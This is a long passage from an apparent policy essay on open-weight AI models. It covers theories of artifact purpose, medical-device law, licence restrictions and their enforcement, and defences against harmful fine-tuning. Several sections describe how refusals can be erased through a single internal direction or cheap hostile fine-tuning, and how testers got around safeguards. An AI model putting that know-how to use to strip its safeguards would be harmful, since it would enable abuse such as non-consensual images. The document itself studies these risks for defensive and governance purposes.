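- The person can justify both beliefs.
- The person either communicated the plan and the beliefs to others, or received the plan along with testimony that its designer held them.

An object can therefore have different functions under different plans. An aspirin tablet is a painkiller when somebody takes an occasional high dose for a headache, and a blood thinner when they take a low dose daily to protect their heart. Some plans are privileged because society has institutionalised them, typically after recognised designers produced them. Following one of these plans is proper use, whereas opening a paint tin with a screwdriver is an alternative use, even if it works perfectly.

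This account suits chat models best, because a developer's model card, example prompts and usage policy together come close to a use plan. A bare base model may have almost no use plan. Houkes and Vermaas notice the same problem with phones, which keep gaining features and so play a role in many plans, "or none clearly".

The account also gives a reason to prefer published purposes to private ones, because other people cannot follow a plan the designer never communicated. By this standard, Google's launch post for Gemma counts for more than its later denial that the model was a consumer tool.

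Under this account, the hobbyist's version has a function if the hobbyist explained how to use it and had good reason to think it worked. It is harder to say whether making the images is its proper use. Everyone on the forum may recognise that use, while wider society condemns it. Houkes and Vermaas accept that proper use can vary by place, as with the Rhine, which is used for industrial cooling on one stretch and for swimming on another. But regulations settle where each use of the river is allowed, and the forum has no comparable authority.

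### Why people keep copying it

The philosopher Preston defends an account that recognises two kinds of function and does not rest on intention. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Artifact* illustrates them with plates. Holding food is a plate's *proper function*, because people have kept making plates for that reason. A plate under a flowerpot also has a *system function* as a saucer, because that is what it now does in a larger arrangement. An inventor's first can-opener has only a system function if it works, and no function at all if it doesn't, whatever the inventor hoped.

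On this account a popular misuse can become a proper function. Preston, quoted by Koslicki, says that "a novel use of an existing item may become a proper function" over time. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, describes functions that changed in ways the makers had not expected. The cigarette-lighter socket in cars now mainly powers portable gadgets. Edison saw the phonograph chiefly as a machine for jobs such as dictation and talking books, and at first resisted using it to reproduce music.

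However, popularity alone does not make a use something's proper function. Eaton cites a survey in which only one paper clip in ten held papers together. Paper clips are still for holding papers, because that use explains why people keep making them. Applying this to a model requires knowing why people copy it. If they copy the hobbyist's version because it makes convincing sexual images of real people, making such images is its proper function. The company's original keeps its function even if many people misuse it, as long as it spreads mainly because designers and researchers find it useful.

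Functions could change much faster for models than for paper clips. A factory has to make each new batch of paper clips, while people can download a million copies of a model from a single popular link in a week. If the company's model spread mainly because of forums that trade sexual images of celebrities, the model would acquire a new proper function, and the company would help reproduce that function by publishing the next version.

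People copy base models largely to train them further, so a base model's purpose may be fine-tuning. If so, the hobbyist who fine-tunes the company's model is using it normally in that respect, and could be criticised only for the choice of images.

None of this makes the images acceptable. Eaton treats function as a standard that an object can meet or miss, and meeting it implies no moral approval, so the hobbyist's model is good of its kind if it helps people abuse others effectively.

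| Account | Base model | Chat model that refuses | Popular abusive fine-tune | Unmodified model that spreads because of a misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's intention (Thomasson) | Something broad, such as predicting text | Helping with most requests and refusing some | Making the images, from the first copy | Still what the maker intended, unless users count as makers of something new |
| Use plan (Houkes and Vermaas) | Many functions, or none clearly | What the published instructions describe | Making the images, if the hobbyist passed on a plan | The misuse is an alternative use until society institutionalises it |
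| History of copying (Preston) | Probably further training | Whatever keeps people copying it | Making the images, once people copy it for that | The misuse becomes a proper function |

The accounts nearly agree about the hobbyist's version, so a court could say that version has a purpose without choosing among them. They disagree most about the unmodified model in the last column, where the developer and the people who spread the model want different things.

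In *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, Artiga tries to combine intention with history. A type of object most clearly has a function when people have reproduced it partly because of some effect, and somebody in control also designs, makes or intends to use it for that effect. The popular fine-tune easily meets both conditions. People make amulets to ward off the evil eye, and that is plainly their function. Artiga argues that history alone can't explain this, because no amulet has ever warded it off.

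### Are refusals a purpose built into the weights?

In *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill* (2014), the philosopher of technology Joseph Pitt argues that technology is value-neutral, meaning that people have values but the things they make do not contain any. A chat model's refusals may seem to be better evidence of purpose than any document, because they are part of the model, but Pitt would resist this conclusion.

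The standard counterexample is a set of low bridges on the roads to Long Island's beaches. According to a disputed story, the planner Robert Moses had them built low to keep out buses, and with them poor and Black New Yorkers. Pitt asks where the value appears in the plans of such a bridge, since an inspector would find only materials and measurements. Many people with different aims also work on any large project, so it seems arbitrary to treat one person's values as the bridge's own. Eaton has a similar doubt about functions, and thinks it would take something like magic to put a maker's goals into an inanimate object.

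In *Can Technology Embody Values?* (2014), Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes distinguish the value designers intend, the value an artefact embodies and the value its use brings about. An artefact embodies a value if somebody designed it for that value and the design can serve it in suitable circumstances. A sea dike embodies safety because engineers designed it to protect the people behind it and it can do so. If nobody maintains the dike and it fails, it does not bring about safety, but the engineers still designed it for that purpose.

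Refusals fit this account well. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to refuse certain requests, and this training works at least when people use the models as released. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) partly answers Pitt's demand for a location. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models and found in each a single pattern of internal activity that largely controlled refusals. Erasing the pattern mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

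Pitt could answer that this finding locates a mechanism but doesn't explain the motive behind it, just as measuring a bridge's height doesn't explain why it was built that way. The pattern alone can't show whether the developer wanted to protect the public or its own reputation. But the developer's records and published policies can help answer that question, and the trained refusals then show that the developer acted on what it wrote.

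Removing a chat model's refusals changes its behaviour but not necessarily its function. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice*, an employer cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine. The gate lost its function and the machine became more dangerous, but it still moulded plastic. A chat model without refusals likewise still answers questions, although it no longer embodies the safety that its developer designed it for. If people then copy the stripped version because it never refuses, Preston's account implies that it gains a new proper function. The hobbyist went further by training the model for a particular new job, which changes its function on all three accounts.

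A law that covers only changes of purpose could miss someone who removes a model's refusals and changes nothing else. The modified model may be much more dangerous even if its purpose is the same.

### A test case: medical devices

Medical-device law has relied on intended use for decades. In the United States, a product is usually a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Under a federal regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, officials look for the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the label. They can infer it from the product's labels, advertising, design or distribution. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) amended the rule in 2021 to clarify that an approved product does not gain a new intended use just because the company knows doctors use it for something else.

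The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines a device's intended purpose as the use stated in the manufacturer's label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. According to Recital 19, general-purpose software is not a medical device, even when people use it in health care.

The EU's Court of Justice had already put the manufacturer's purpose ahead of what a product can do in *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012). BioSemi sold equipment that recorded electrical activity in the brain, and its competitor Brain Products complained that the equipment lacked medical device certification. BioSemi replied that it did not intend the equipment for medical use. The court held that equipment for investigating a bodily process is a medical device only if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose.

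A developer can therefore often stay outside these laws by saying that its general chatbot is not for diagnosis or treatment, even if many people ask it about their symptoms. In January 2026, OpenAI reported that more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health. The same month, it launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records, and said that this too was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

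Bean and colleagues tested how well such advice works in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026). They gave 1,298 people medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three models, including the open-weight Llama 3, or to a control group that could use any other source. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right kind of care in 56.3%. People who used the models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

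A regulator that tested only the models' knowledge would have badly overestimated how much they helped people. Trials with real users can reveal that error, but medical-device law can't require them of a developer it doesn't cover.

Users also see fewer warnings now. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to several generations of language models. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models. They also tested models that interpret medical images on 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin pictures, and the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. A company can still disclaim medical use in its terms, but few patients will read the disclaimer there.

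In *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) compared models' answers with the FDA's criteria for medical devices and found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 readily gave the kind of advice that would make purpose-built software a medical device.

Regulators have mostly kept the test of intended use. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on software that supports clinical decisions relaxed its approach to some tools for doctors. But Congress exempted such software only if it is for health professionals and lets them independently review the basis of its recommendations. A chatbot that advises patients on diagnosis does not qualify for this exemption, so its developer has a strong reason to deny any medical purpose.

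The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, took a similar position in 2023, saying that a general-purpose language model was unlikely to be a medical device if its developer made no medical claims, but that a model developed or adapted for medical purposes probably was. A company that fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to diagnose patients and sold the result could become a device manufacturer, while OpenAI would probably remain outside the medical device rules.

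This result is sensible for the fine-tuned product, and it shows an advantage of defining a medical device by intended use rather than capability. Someone who sells a useless cancer scanner is selling a medical device because they claim it detects cancer. If the law covered only products that could detect cancer, it would exclude the useless scanner, whose buyers might need protection most.

Intended use works badly as a test when a product can do a job and people rely on it for that job, but the maker says it isn't meant for that job. The maker then has considerable control over whether the law applies. The US rule partly fixes this by letting officials consider design and distribution as well as labels. Since OpenAI publicised how well gpt-oss-120b handles health questions, officials could reasonably treat giving health information as one of its intended uses, although that falls short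 of diagnosis.

### Telling a purpose from a capability

A usable rule would need evidence that somebody built, promoted or kept distributing a model *because* it could do a particular thing. One way to find it is to ask what the developer would have done differently if nobody had wanted that use. A model trained on most of the public internet will pick up medical knowledge whether or not its developer intends it for medical use. But a developer would be unlikely to pay doctors to write thousands of example answers unless it wanted the model to give medical advice.

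Design choices of this kind deserve the most weight, followed by instructions and marketing from the time of release. A disclaimer should count only if it fits the other evidence. The history of copying could count too, but only once the developer has learned of it and chosen to publish another version, because otherwise strangers could determine a developer's purpose without its knowledge.

Under this rule, the hobbyist's version has a specific purpose, since only that purpose explains the choice of training images. The company's first release has only broad creative and research purposes, provided the company collected the sexual images in its training data indiscriminately. If the company had deliberately gathered them to improve the model's nudes, realistic nudity would be one of the model's purposes, though sexual images of real people still might not be. A bare base model would often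 have no specific purpose to depart from, and any duties would then have to depend on risk or capability.

The rule would also stop developers from using generality as an excuse. A company that separately tunes and tests one model for health, law and programming has given it at least three specific purposes, and could owe the duties that go with each.

Courts could apply such a rule only if they could find out why the developer chose its data and tests. Makers of medical devices already have to document how they design their products. Developers of open-weight models seldom publish comparable records, so lawmakers would have to require them to keep dated notes on what they trained and tested each model to do, and to produce those notes in a dispute.

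## Do written use restrictions change what people do with the weights?

A list of forbidden uses may be good evidence of a developer's purpose without changing what people do with the model once they download it. But a restriction that no court would enforce might still deter people who believe it binds them.

A use restriction can influence the person running a model only if it exists and reaches them. Researchers have measured both conditions on a large scale, but they know much less about what people do after reading a restriction.

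### How many models have restrictions

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They searched the model cards for safety-related words, using categories from the US standards agency NIST, and recorded which models had a licence and an acceptable use policy. They found that:

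- 498 models (99.6%) had a model card of some kind
- 425 (85.0%) had an explicit licence
- 376 (75.2%) had some safety-specific information
- 106 (21.2%) had a use policy, either inside the licence or separate from it.

Permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0 and MIT, covered 307 of the models (61.4%). The number of safety-related words in a model's card depended mainly on which company made the model and had almost no relation to how often people downloaded the model.

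Counting words is a rough method, because a card that advertises a model's skill at computer security may score as high as one that warns about hacking. The sample also leaves out obscure models like the hobbyist's. And a study of documents cannot show whether people behaved better with the 106 models that had a policy than with the rest.

Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models on its website, but people who download the models may never see it. Alibaba released most of them under Apache 2.0 and a few under MIT, and neither the licences nor the model cards mention the policy. Chae and colleagues therefore didn't count the Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of their 500-model sample, as having a policy. Counting them would have raised the share of models with a policy to about 40%.

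Someone could read everything that comes with a Qwen model without learning that Alibaba forbids certain uses. Someone who did find the policy could point out that the Apache 2.0 license doesn't require users to obey it.

Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" that records which other models influenced a model and how it behaved when testers tried to misuse it. They also propose standard wording for use policies and a revised version of Apache 2.0 with the policy attached. The revised licence would remove the contradiction in Qwen's documents, but it would no longer meet the Open Source Definition. The licence would not make misuse easier to detect, so they rely on users to report violations and on hosting sites to remove models repeatedly linked to misuse.

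The number of models with use restrictions has grown, but their share of licensed models has not. *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 45,000 models on Hugging Face had licences with use restrictions in January 2024, roughly a quarter of those analysed. A year or so later, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) found such licences on almost 80,000 models, or 12.1% of the nearly 650,000 that had any licence. Permissive licences had grown much faster.

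### What happens when people copy a model

Most fine-tuned models keep the licence label of the model they came from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced which were fine-tuned from others. The licences differed in 14.98% of the 320,065 pairs of an original model and its fine-tuned version.

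Most of the changes were from restrictive licences to permissive or copyleft ones. When the 20 most common licences were put in the order that best fitted the changes, 84% of the changes followed it. Google's Gemma licence came first, and models under it most often changed to Apache 2.0 or MIT, even though the Gemma licence requires people who share a derived model to pass on a copy of its terms.

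The 85% figure isn't the share of restrictions that survive, because many of the originals had permissive licences, so their fine-tuned versions had no use restrictions to lose. Some fine-tuned versions with a new label may also still carry the restrictions, since a licence like BigCode's lets people pass them on under a different label.

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for Python projects that named any of 9,112 popular models, and kept the 136,375 projects whose code loaded the model. Where a model had a licence written for machine learning, the category that includes most use restrictions, only 0.4% of the links between models and projects led to a project with the same kind of licence. By the team's rules, 35.5% of all links violated the model's licence.

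The result depends heavily on those rules. The violation rate was 1.1% under one older set of rules and 3.2% under another. Both sets were written for ordinary software and largely omit the special terms of AI licences, so they probably undercount violations. But the new rules may overcount them. For example, a project's only connection to a model may be a line of code that downloads it from Hugging Face, and putting that code under the MIT licence doesn't change the model's licence.

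People also neglect much easier duties, such as keeping the licence text and copyright notice, as MIT and Apache 2.0 require. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked 4,077 models with permissive labels and found the full licence text in only 4.2%. Of the applications that used a model with a proper notice, 5.75% kept the notice.

Keeping a notice takes almost no effort and doesn't stop anyone from doing what they want. So when a restriction disappears, carelessness is often a better explanation than a wish to do something forbidden. Software may also be part of the cause. Laufer and colleagues found that a derived model's card was on average about half as long as the original's, and that about 30% of derived models had cards with phrases such as "automatically generated". If upload tools copied the original's restrictions by default,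 many more people would see them, though the hobbyist in the invented case could still delete the ban on sexual images.

These audits could detect that the hobbyist republished the model without the ban, but not that the third person made images of the neighbour or that somebody else read the ban and gave up a similar plan.

### Why violations are hard to see

McDuff and colleagues (2025) argue that developers urgently need tools to track whether people obey use restrictions. Existing software can scan a project's code and detect that it uses a restricted model, but it is much worse at detecting what the model is used for. For example, a charity that writes fundraising emails and a fraudster who writes fake ones could run exactly the same code.

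The paper discusses hidden fingerprints that could identify a model after somebody renames it, watermarks that could connect an image to the model that made it, and a public forum where people could report violations. But a watermark cannot show whether the woman in an image agreed to it, so somebody would still have to investigate.

The authors also ran a website that helps developers write a licence. Between March 2024 and May 2025, people used it to create 308 licences, not counting obvious tests. This is decent evidence that developers want to restrict how others use their work, but it doesn't measure whether anyone complies.

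### The enforcement record

Developers have rarely acted against people who break their terms. Henderson and Lemley reviewed the record in 2025 and found that companies had suspended some accounts on their own platforms but had never sued for money or an injunction.

Almost all the licences for Stable Diffusion contain terms that would prohibit making intimate images of people without their consent, and many people had used the model to make them. Henderson and Lemley thought these uses were perfect test cases for enforcing the terms in court. Cost does not fully explain the lack of lawsuits, since some model developers are among the world's largest companies.

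The weakness of the legal case is a better explanation, because a developer that sued and lost would show everyone that its terms were unenforceable. Winning could also be awkward, because websites increasingly forbid AI companies to train on their content, and a ruling that enforced the developer's terms might strengthen the websites' terms too.

McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that responsible-use clauses had not been tested in court. In 2026, Chae and colleagues still doubted that use policies were enforceable.

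Public authorities have been more active. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make intimate images of people without their consent. The suit relied on California's law against unfair business practices, which would apply even if the original models had come with no restrictions.

### Hosting sites as enforcers

A hosting site can remove a model without waiting for a court. Hugging Face's content policy allows it to restrict material that violates "an applicable License" (Gorwa and Veale, *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, 2023). The site can therefore act on a licence term even if copyright does not protect the weights.

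In 2023, Hugging Face removed a model that let people make audio of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing. Its staff cited the licence of an underlying voice-conversion project, which banned religious and political activities. Hugging Face later said that the rights holder had asked for the removal, but it remained unclear whether officials had pressured anyone.

The restriction did get the model removed from the site, but in many countries making a political leader sing is lawful satire. GitHub responded differently in 2021, when a request from China cited Chinese law against similar tools. It apparently refused to remove them worldwide, since many were still accessible from Europe two years later. A host that enforces any licence its users choose may enforce rules that few people would defend.

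Hugging Face could remove the hobbyist's model without relying on the company's licence, because its own policy also restricts sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. A licence term matters more for uses the host has no rule against, such as giving medical advice without a doctor's supervision.

Removal doesn't always last either, even on the same site. In 2019, GitHub took down versions of DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Gorwa and Veale found that several copies still appeared to be available on GitHub in the autumn of 2023.

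### Llama and the Chinese military

The best-known violation of a use restriction involved Meta's Llama. On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported on a paper that six Chinese researchers had published in June. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of China's People's Liberation Army.

The researchers had fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters to answer military questions. They called it ChatBIT and said it could help gather intelligence and support operational decisions. Their training data included only about 100,000 military dialogue records, and Reuters could not confirm how capable the model was.

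Meta's policy forbade using Llama for military purposes, warfare or espionage. A Meta executive told Reuters that any use by the People's Liberation Army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The company also said that one outdated model mattered little given how much China was investing in AI.

Three days later, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US government agencies working on defence and national security, and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. It made a similar exception for agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Meta had probably been preparing the announcement since before the Reuters report, since it named more than a dozen partner companies, although it looked like a reply.

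A developer can easily relax its own ban. Meta could waive its ban for some users without asking anyone else, including people who had chosen or improved Llama partly because of the ban. Adding a restriction later is much harder. A stricter policy can apply to the next version, but people who already have the old one can keep using it under the old terms.

Other developers have changed their licence terms between releases. McDuff and colleagues report that DeepSeek used a licence with use restrictions for its V3 model and then released R1 under the MIT licence. Stability AI moved Stable Diffusion from a restricted licence to an open-source one and back. A stated purpose therefore applies to a particular release rather than to a company's models in general and, after an exception like Meta's, to a particular group of users.

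It would be fair to judge each user by the terms that applied at the time. The Chinese researchers broke Meta's ban, even though Meta later let American agencies do similar work. But after November 2024, Meta could no longer plausibly say that military use in itself was contrary to Llama's purpose, because it objected only to use by some militaries.

The case is limited evidence of how such bans affect behaviour. The ban did not stop this group, who were confident enough to publish a paper about their work, but nobody knows how many other people it stopped. Chinese companies had also released capable open models by then, so the researchers could have built much the same tool without breaking Meta's ban.

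### Firms that want to stay out of trouble

Restrictions may have more effect on companies that care about their reputation. McDuff and colleagues (2024) argue that use restrictions deter misuse even without aggressive enforcement, because corporations have legal teams that check compliance with the terms they accept.

This is plausible, but the paper offers little direct evidence for it. The authors interviewed four people who had released AI projects under responsible AI licences and asked what they thought the restrictions would achieve. They did not interview any companies that had considered a forbidden use and abandoned it.

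Henderson and Lemley give other reasons to expect restrictions to deter people. A company may obey a term that might not be enforceable because fighting a lawsuit would be expensive even if the company won. The two have also personally seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms. They cite research by the law professor Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people often feel bound by a contract that no court would enforce.

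These reasons apply far more to a hospital than to someone who wants to make abusive images. They may also apply to a safety researcher, who could drop a plan to test how easily users can remove a model's refusals. If this pattern is typical, restrictions reduce careless harm more than deliberate harm and also prevent some useful research.

### Evidence against the developer

A ban can also help an injured person who sues the developer. In the invented case, the company forbade sexual images of real people, which showed that it did not want people to make them but had thought that they might. If the neighbour sued over foreseeable misuse, the ban would make it harder for the company to claim that nobody had expected such images.

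A ban's value as evidence of what a developer had in mind depends on where it came from, and many developers copy their restrictions from somebody else. On McDuff and colleagues' website, ten restrictions, including a ban on altering a person's appearance without their informed consent, were compulsory and so appeared in all 308 licences. A compulsory clause is weak evidence that a particular developer had considered the danger. A ban on making malware was optional, and only 19% of users included it. A developer that selected the malware ban, or wrote its own ban on sexual images, probably had that misuse in mind.

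Developers' conduct can be further evidence that they expect people to ignore a use restriction. Gorwa and Veale describe a face-swapping project on GitHub whose developers wrote that it was not for "inappropriate content". Some contributors still used anonymous accounts, which is unusual on a site where programmers build their reputations, so they evidently expected some uses that they did not want to be associated with.

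If a ban helps claimants, a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to leave it out, but that would often be bad advice. The company could hardly deny having expected such well-known misuse anyway, and without the ban it would lose its best evidence that it disapproved.

US evidence law partly protects developers that add a ban after an injury. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant generally cannot use a later precaution to prove that the defendant was careless or that its product was defective. But the rule covers only measures that would have made the injury less likely, so a developer relying on it would have to argue that a written ban might have stopped the hobbyist. The rule does not cover a ban published with the weights, before anyone was hurt.

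### What data would settle the question

Chae and colleagues call for long-term studies comparing misuse of models with stronger and weaker governance documents, and for controlled experiments on how people who build on the models behave. They warn that it would be hard to establish cause and effect.

Simple comparisons between models with and without use restrictions would be misleading. If researchers found less abuse of models with restrictions, the restrictions might have worked, or people planning abuse might have chosen other models. DeepSeek's change of licence would not make a good test either, because R1 differed from V3 in ability and fame as well as in its licence terms.

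A hosting site such as Hugging Face could run a better experiment. Hugging Face already lets developers require people to accept a licence and share their contact details before downloading a model. It could keep the same restrictions for everyone but require a random half of downloaders to read and accept a short list of forbidden uses, while the other half got the usual link to the licence. Researchers could then count how many people in each group published a fine-tuned model for a forbidden purpose over the following year.

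The experiment would have to be very large. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would misuse the model, and that reading the list would halve this rate. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of misuse, and 7.84 reflects the usual standards of a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With rates of 0.0001 and 0.00005, each group needs about 470,000 people. If researchers could see only a tenth of the misuse, each group would need about 4.7 million. Only the most popular models have so many downloads, and some of those are repeat downloads by the same people or by automated systems.

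Researchers would also need to follow people rather than models. If the list only led abusers to download a rival's model, misuse of the first model would fall but the neighbour would be no safer. The experiment would also miss anyone who made images at home without publishing them, or who got the file elsewhere.

The effect on companies would be easier to study. Researchers could ask a random sample of firms which open-weight models their lawyers had rejected in the past year, for which uses, and because of which license terms. They could then ask whether each firm dropped the project or switched to a model licensed under Apache 2.0.

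## Can developers foresee and prevent harmful fine-tuning?

In the invented case, the hobbyist removed the company's ban on sexual images by republishing the model without it. If written bans do so little to stop people like the hobbyist, it matters more whether the company could have built or released its model in a safer way. US courts commonly ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Blame similarly depends on what the company could have done, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible, a principle philosophers call "ought implies can".

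### How common harmful versions are

Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that researchers have found others made for malicious tasks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reach much the same conclusion in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, but the two reviews share several authors, so the second adds little independent support.

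People sometimes remove a model's refusals for harmless reasons. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) lists several "uncensored" models, including one from the search company Perplexity, which retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that are politically sensitive in China. The figure of thousands therefore includes some harmless models, and it also leaves out every version that was never published.

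Removing a model's refusals takes little time or money. According to Casper and colleagues, hostile fine-tuning has consistently needed only dozens of steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, to undo the best methods for making a model refuse or forget. Even an attack that takes thousands of steps may last only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Some users don't need to retrain a model to get around its safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of two leading open-weight models in 2026, and its report *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that safeguards hardly interfered. One of the models occasionally refused a task, but the testers easily got around the refusals.

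A company that publishes a capable model today can expect somebody to strip its safeguards or retrain it for abuse. It can't predict who will do this or whom they will hurt, but courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

When testing a model, some developers now assume that someone will fine-tune it to cause harm. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI accepts that a rigorous assessment should cover the feasible ways a malicious party could modify the weights.

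Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, did this before the company published the models in August 2025. They acted as an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They first retrained the larger model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on those requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

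On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored about 0% because it always refused to answer. The retrained version scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%. A developer that tested only the released version would have badly underestimated what the weights could do.

On most tests, though, the retrained model did no better than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" danger level. The extra training barely improved the model's hacking, and the model could not complete a simulated network attack without hints. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to publish.

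The test was limited because Wallace and colleagues had fairly little specialised training data and did not try to restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A reassuring result is also weaker evidence than an alarming one. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests "can show that an AI system is dangerous" but not that it is safe (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

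Casper and colleagues looked for other leading open-weight models whose developers had reported such a test before release and found none. At least one company, the American AI developer Thinking Machines, has since followed OpenAI's example. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company retrained its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests. The retrained versions gave no more help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats than existing open models did.

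Zhang wants developers to write down, before they test a model, what kind of attacker they have in mind, including the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. Medical researchers similarly publish their plans before a trial, which makes it harder to change the question to fit the results. Tse and colleagues would allow an unrestricted release only if the risk is acceptable for the original model, versions with their safeguards removed and maliciously fine-tuned versions. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous abilities more in larger models.

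After these publications, a developer can hardly claim that it never thought of hostile fine-tuning. But most of this work is about weapons and hacking. Zhang deliberately considers only these dangers, and both OpenAI and Thinking Machines retrained their models to look for them. Sexual images of real people get much less attention, although people already make them in large numbers.

The company in the invented case could have fine-tuned its own model on lawful images of consenting adults to see how quickly it learned. If a modern AI chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a test using the hobbyist's 10^19 FLOP would take one chip about seven hours and cost roughly $20 at $3 an hour.

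### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model acquires most of its knowledge in the first and longest stage of training. Developers train it to refuse harmful requests later, which mostly leaves that knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to undo the refusal training. If the developer removes the dangerous material before training starts, the attacker has to find that material and train the model on it.

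O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with information about biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance*. Their 6.9-billion-parameter models still resisted hostile fine-tuning after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of AI safety research. Methods that developers apply after training have done much worse. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model.

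Filtering also required little computing, which Casper and colleagues put at less than 1% of the amount needed to train the model. Tse and colleagues report no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. However, the filter removed many harmless documents, and their loss might affect biologists more than programmers.

Filtering has a serious gap, because a model can still use information that it didn't learn in training. When the researchers gave their filtered model a relevant textbook or scientific paper, it could still answer questions about biological threats. A user could also connect such a model to a search engine, and the developer could not block the search. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model without training in biology would search less well than one with it, just as a layperson would, but they know of no direct test of this in large models.

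Filtering out only part of the relevant training data may have no effect. OpenAI cut several biology datasets to about half their size for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this cut, and found no clear difference in biology performance.

Results from small models also may not carry over to large ones. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in bigger models. That is encouraging, but the largest open-weight models have more than a thousand times as many parameters. The same paper describes Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Other researchers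 later fine-tuned it on such genomes and improved some of its dangerous abilities. Nobody knows how much the filtering helped, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tests a newer method that combines filtering the unwanted text out of ordinary training with repeatedly adjusting the weights during training to make the model worse at predicting such text. The experiments used medical research as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For a model with a billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to reach the level of an unfiltered model.

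If this result held for images, and the hobbyist's 10^19 FLOP had been enough to retrain a filtered model, the newer method would raise that to 2 × 10^20 FLOP. This would take nearly six days on one chip and cost about $420, which might deter somebody who was only curious, but not a business that sells such images. The compute would still be far below a third of that used for the original model, the threshold at which the European Commission treats a modifier as a provider. Finding 20 times as many suitable images might be the bigger obstacle, though Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much a shortage of data holds attackers back.

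The choice of medical text also shows that suppression can remove useful abilities. A model that knows no medicine is hard to misuse in that field, but a hospital has little use for it.

### How much hacking ability Moonshot removed

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried to reduce the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable open-weight models, by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data before release. It released the model through its apps on 23 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes the model as having roughly 3 trillion parameters.

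Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
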